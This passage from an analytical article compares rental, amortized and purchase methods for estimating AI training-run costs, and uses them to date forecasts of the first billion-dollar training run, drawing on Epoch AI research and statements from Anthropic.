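The $38 billion includes the building and its electrical connections, which the purchase estimate for GPT-4 leaves out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At the same proportions, GPT-4's $800 million of hardware would have needed about $370 million of buildings and other infrastructure. At the annual rate in Epoch AI's model, 13% of a facility's cost,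 a 95-day run would add roughly $13 million.

Both hardware estimates for GPT-4 also leave out financing. At an illustrative 8% a year, tying up $455 million for 95 days costs about $9 million. The amortized formula divides by every hour in the year, so it assigns a run none of the cost of idle time. If the chips were busy 80% of the time, including idle time would raise the cost of each working hour by 25%.

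With these added, the estimate for GPT-4 rises from about $40 million to nearly $80 million, almost the same as the rental estimate. The close match is partly luck, because the 8% and 80% are round guesses. But ordinary costs of ownership could plausibly account for much of the gap between the amortized and rental figures, even without counting the cloud provider's profit.

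## How far the estimates differ and what that does to forecasts

GPT-4's rental estimate is about twice its amortized estimate, and Cottier and colleagues found the same ratio on average across the frontier models they studied. Of the four models below, only Google's Gemini Ultra has a ratio far from two.

| Model | Rental | Amortized | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $78 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
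| BLOOM | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million | 2.2–2.5 |
| OPT-175B | $1.5 million | $0.7 million | 2.1 |
| Gemini Ultra | $191 million | $30 million | 6.4 |

Gemini Ultra's gap is so wide because the rental estimate includes the profit Google makes on outside customers, while the amortized estimate values Google's TPUs closer to cost, at about $5,170 each. That figure is a compromise between the TPUs' manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU.

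Leaving electricity aside, using the GPU price would raise Gemini Ultra's amortized cost to about $70 million and lower the ratio to 2.7, not far from the other models' ratios. Using the manufacturing cost would lower the amortized cost to about $13 million and raise the ratio to 15.

Which model cost more can depend on the method. At rental prices, Gemini Ultra cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-4, but its amortized cost was a quarter lower than GPT-4's. Comparing the AI Index's figure for Gemini Ultra with the figure for GPT-4 in the paper by Cottier and colleagues gives a ratio of almost five, which neither method supports.

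### Two checks against known costs

Developers rarely publish both how much computing a training run used and what it cost. Cottier and colleagues found two models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, with a reported cost they could compare with their estimates.

Training BLOOM's largest model took 1.16 million A100 chip-hours. The whole project cost about €3 million, according to the grant description, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. If the run also used 37% of the money, it cost about $1.2 million, or $1.03 per chip-hour. The rental estimate is $1.71 per chip-hour, and the amortized estimate is $0.69 to $0.78.

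Cottier and colleagues count this in favour of the amortized method, but the margin is narrow. The $1.2 million is 1.3 to 1.5 times the amortized estimate, while the rental estimate is about 1.7 times the $1.2 million. BLOOM's developers also gave a rougher figure, the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. Taking 37% of that gives $0.7–1.9 million, a range that includes the amortized estimate and ends just below the rental one.

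For OPT-175B, by contrast, both estimates are lower than the cost Meta's researchers recorded. They noted $2,500 an hour in their logbook, which comes to $1.98 million for the 793.5-hour training run. The rental estimate is 25% lower than that, and the amortized estimate is 65% lower. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the cluster cost more per hour than its number of GPUs would imply, or that the logbook's approximate figure was too high.

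Alternatively, the $2,500 an hour may itself have been a rental price, or an internal charge modelled on one, in which case the rental method was always likely to come closer. Any check of this kind has the same problem, because whoever reported the "known" cost also had to choose how to price the computing. Neither the grant nor the hourly charge shows how much value the hardware lost.

The two checks suggest that both methods give costs of the right size when the chip-hours are known. They provide little evidence about GPT-4, because chip-hours are the weakest input to its estimate and its run cost many times more than either of the runs checked.

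### How large the errors are

Cottier and colleagues also ran a simulation to find how far off their estimates could be. They repeatedly drew a random value for each input from a plausible range and recalculated the cost each time. The range for the server factor, for example, was 1.3 to 2.1, which is wider than the spread in their own data. The table gives the middle 90% of the results as multiples of the central estimate.

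| Estimate | Models trained on GPUs | Models trained on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 4 |
| Amortized | 0.3 to 4 | 0.2 to 5 |

The amortized cost estimate for GPT-4 ranges from $12 million to $160 million. The $78 million rental estimate is well within that range, so the gap between the methods is smaller than the uncertainty in the amortized estimate. For Gemini Ultra, the amortized range is $6 million to $150 million, and the $191 million rental estimate is above it.

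The choice of method still matters when the errors are this large. For models trained on GPUs, the biggest source of error is the number of chip-hours, but an error there doesn't change the ratio between the rental and amortized estimates. Errors in chip-hours also vary from model to model, so they partly cancel out in an average, whereas switching from amortized costs to rental prices raises nearly every estimate. A study of 40 models can therefore estimate the growth in costs fairly well, even if the level of costs remains uncertain by a factor of two.

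### Growth rates

Cottier and colleagues measured how training costs grew from late 2015 to the end of 2023 among models that were in the top ten for training compute when they came out.

| Method | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 | 41 |
| Rental | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.1 | 36 |
| Purchase | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.0 | 40 |
| Amortized, without TPUs | about 3 times | 2.4–3.7 | 22 |

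The first three rates are close because two estimates in a constant ratio grow at the same rate. If renting always cost twice as much as the amortized hardware, both costs would double in the same time. Changing the method affects the trend only if the ratio between the two prices drifts, or if training times or the sample of models change.

Taken at face value, the rates of 2.5 and 2.4 imply that the ratio of rental to amortized cost grew by about 4% a year. The difference is not statistically significant, though, and it was larger in the first version of the study, from June 2024, which reported 2.6 for rental and 2.4 for amortized. The extreme depreciation rate that raised the amortized estimates by 30% also had no significant effect on their growth.

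The ratio of rental to amortized estimates could change more in future. In 2026, rents for older chips rose while their value under the amortization formula kept falling. If that continued for a few years, rental estimates would grow noticeably faster than amortized ones for the same use of computing.

A longer training run raises the rental and amortized estimates but not the purchase estimate, because it needs no extra chips. Training times for notable models were growing by about 1.2 times a year, so if amortized costs grew 2.4 times a year, purchase costs should have grown about 2.0 times. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.5 times instead, and they attribute the difference to each analysis covering different models. Using more chips raises all three estimates. Larger clusters have probably been the main source of growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on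 AI Models*.

Estimated growth depends more on which models are included than on the accounting method. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises growth in amortized cost from 2.4 to about 3, which is statistically significant and a much bigger change than switching between methods produces. The uncertain TPU prices may explain part of this, but the exclusion also removes 19 of the 41 models, so some of the change may come from comparing different developers. Growth is similar using the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, but slower when models are selected by their distance from the long-term compute trend, which leaves out many early models.

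### When a training run costs a billion dollars

A constant gap has no effect on growth, but it does change the date when costs reach a given threshold. If a run costs C today and costs grow g-fold each year, they reach a threshold T after ln(T/C) ÷ ln g years. A method that makes every estimate k times as high replaces C with kC, and the threshold arrives earlier by:

ln k ÷ ln g years

The threshold itself drops out, so the shift is the same for a billion dollars as for ten billion. It gets smaller as growth gets faster:

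| Gap between estimates (k) | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 4 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 20 | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |

Cottier and colleagues used amortized costs to forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The dates below come from applying their growth rates to the three GPT-4 estimates, starting from the model's release in March 2023.

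| Method | GPT-4 | Growth per year | Billion-dollar run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $800 million | 2.5 | mid-2023 |
| Rental | $78 million | 2.5 | around the end of 2025 |
| Amortized | $40 million | 2.4 | around the end of 2026 |
| Amortized, fast growth | $40 million | 2.9 | early 2026 |
| Amortized, slow growth | $40 million | 2.0 | late 2027 |

Switching between rental and amortized costs moves the forecast date by about a year. Uncertainty in the amortized growth rate alone produces a range of more than a year and a half. Uncertainty in GPT-4's own cost matters even more. If that cost was between 0.3 and 4 times the central estimate and costs grow 2.4 times a year, the date could fall anywhere from spring 2025 to spring 2028. Only the purchase estimate gives a clearly different date, because it starts so much higher.

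All these dates also assume that the cost of the most expensive run grows at the same rate as the cost of the top ten models as a group. One developer's decision to build or postpone a very large model could easily make that assumption wrong.

### What happened after the forecast

Epoch AI's later estimates of cost growth are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year, still within the 2.0–2.9 interval of the original amortized estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year, well above that interval, but does not state the pricing method, models or period behind the figure.

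According to the same page, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives about 1.4, close to the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. The 3.5 may therefore describe language models since 2020, whereas the original 2.4 also covers game-playing systems and other models going back to late 2015. If so, both rates could be right, and the increase from 2.4 to 3.5 would not show that costs had started to grow faster.

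The choice between them greatly changes a forecast. If the amortized cost of the largest training run had grown by a factor of 3.5 each year from GPT-4's $40 million, it would have passed $1 billion in autumn 2025.

Estimates for actual models suggest that training costs have grown more slowly than 2.4 times a year since GPT-4. Poleg's chart, which uses Epoch AI's amortized estimates in 2023 dollars, shows the most expensive known run in July 2026 at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, they would have reached about $740 million by then. At 3.5 times a year, they would have reached about $2.6 billion.

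A tenfold rise over that period means costs grew only about 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of the original interval. This probably understates the growth, because the database has cost estimates for only some models and the leading developers disclose little about their newest ones. The chart also tracks a running record, which stays flat until a known model beats it. If the record dates from July 2025, for instance, costs grew about 2.7 times a year until then.

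xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, gives a sense of what the largest runs cost. Epoch AI has described it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the assumptions from the earlier worked example, that is about 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million at $2 each. Half of that, as a rough amortized cost, is $350 million, close to the level on Poleg's chart. If the run had lasted six months, it would have needed about 80,000 chips, which would cost $2.4 billion at $30,000 each. By this rough calculation, Grok 4 was a billion-dollar run only on a purchase basis.

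The rental estimate is close enough to the $1 billion threshold that small changes in assumptions matter. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the same run would cost about $950 million, and slightly lower utilization would raise that above $1 billion.

### Statements from Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected billion-dollar training runs sooner. He said on a New York Times podcast in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, and up to ten billion within the following two years. He did not say how he was pricing the computing. Cottier and colleagues read the remark as implying an amortized cost, but it fits a rental bill at least as well, and he could also have meant the price of buying a cluster.

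The purchase cost of GPT-4's hardware was already close to a billion dollars, so on that basis Amodei's remark about 2024 was hardly a forecast. On the other two measures it was well ahead of the trend, since growth from GPT-4 would have put the largest run at about $400 million in rental cost and $190 million in amortized cost by the end of 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following year, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars, "though future models will be much bigger", according to a note by Mollick quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train*. Amodei was talking about the industry's largest runs, so this doesn't contradict him, but it shows that a well-known model can cost far less than those runs.

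McCandlish's December 2026 statement that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models also affects forecasts. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit he gave for most of that year's models, 10²⁶ FLOP, includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

Changing the pricing method cannot correct an overestimate of compute. The error inflates even a purchase estimate if the researcher worked out the size of the cluster from the compute. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 per year, overestimating compute by a factor of two brings a forecast date forward by 0.8 years, as much as confusing rental cost with amortized cost does.

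Estimates can realistically differ by a factor of two. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI training runs, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. Replying to backslashN after the disclosure, he halved that to 25,000. He also pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones, such as Claude Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those are the models that matter for a billion-dollar threshold, and the statement sets no limit on their compute.

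Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That would explain the low figures, and it bears on the trend as well. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $140 million in rent at the worked example's prices. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

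If he is right, the cost of final runs could level off while developers' total spending keeps climbing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If run costs did level off, extrapolating the cost of a single run from those budgets would put the first billion-dollar run much too early.

Anthropic's plans don't yet point to a levelling off. The company has delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, until January 2027. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the worked example's prices, that would cost about $2.1 billion to rent and perhaps $1 billion amortized. The amortized figure is close to what Cottier and colleagues forecast for the start of 2027. Newer chips would probably make the run cheaper, and McCandlish says outside estimates like Nesov's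 have generally been too high.
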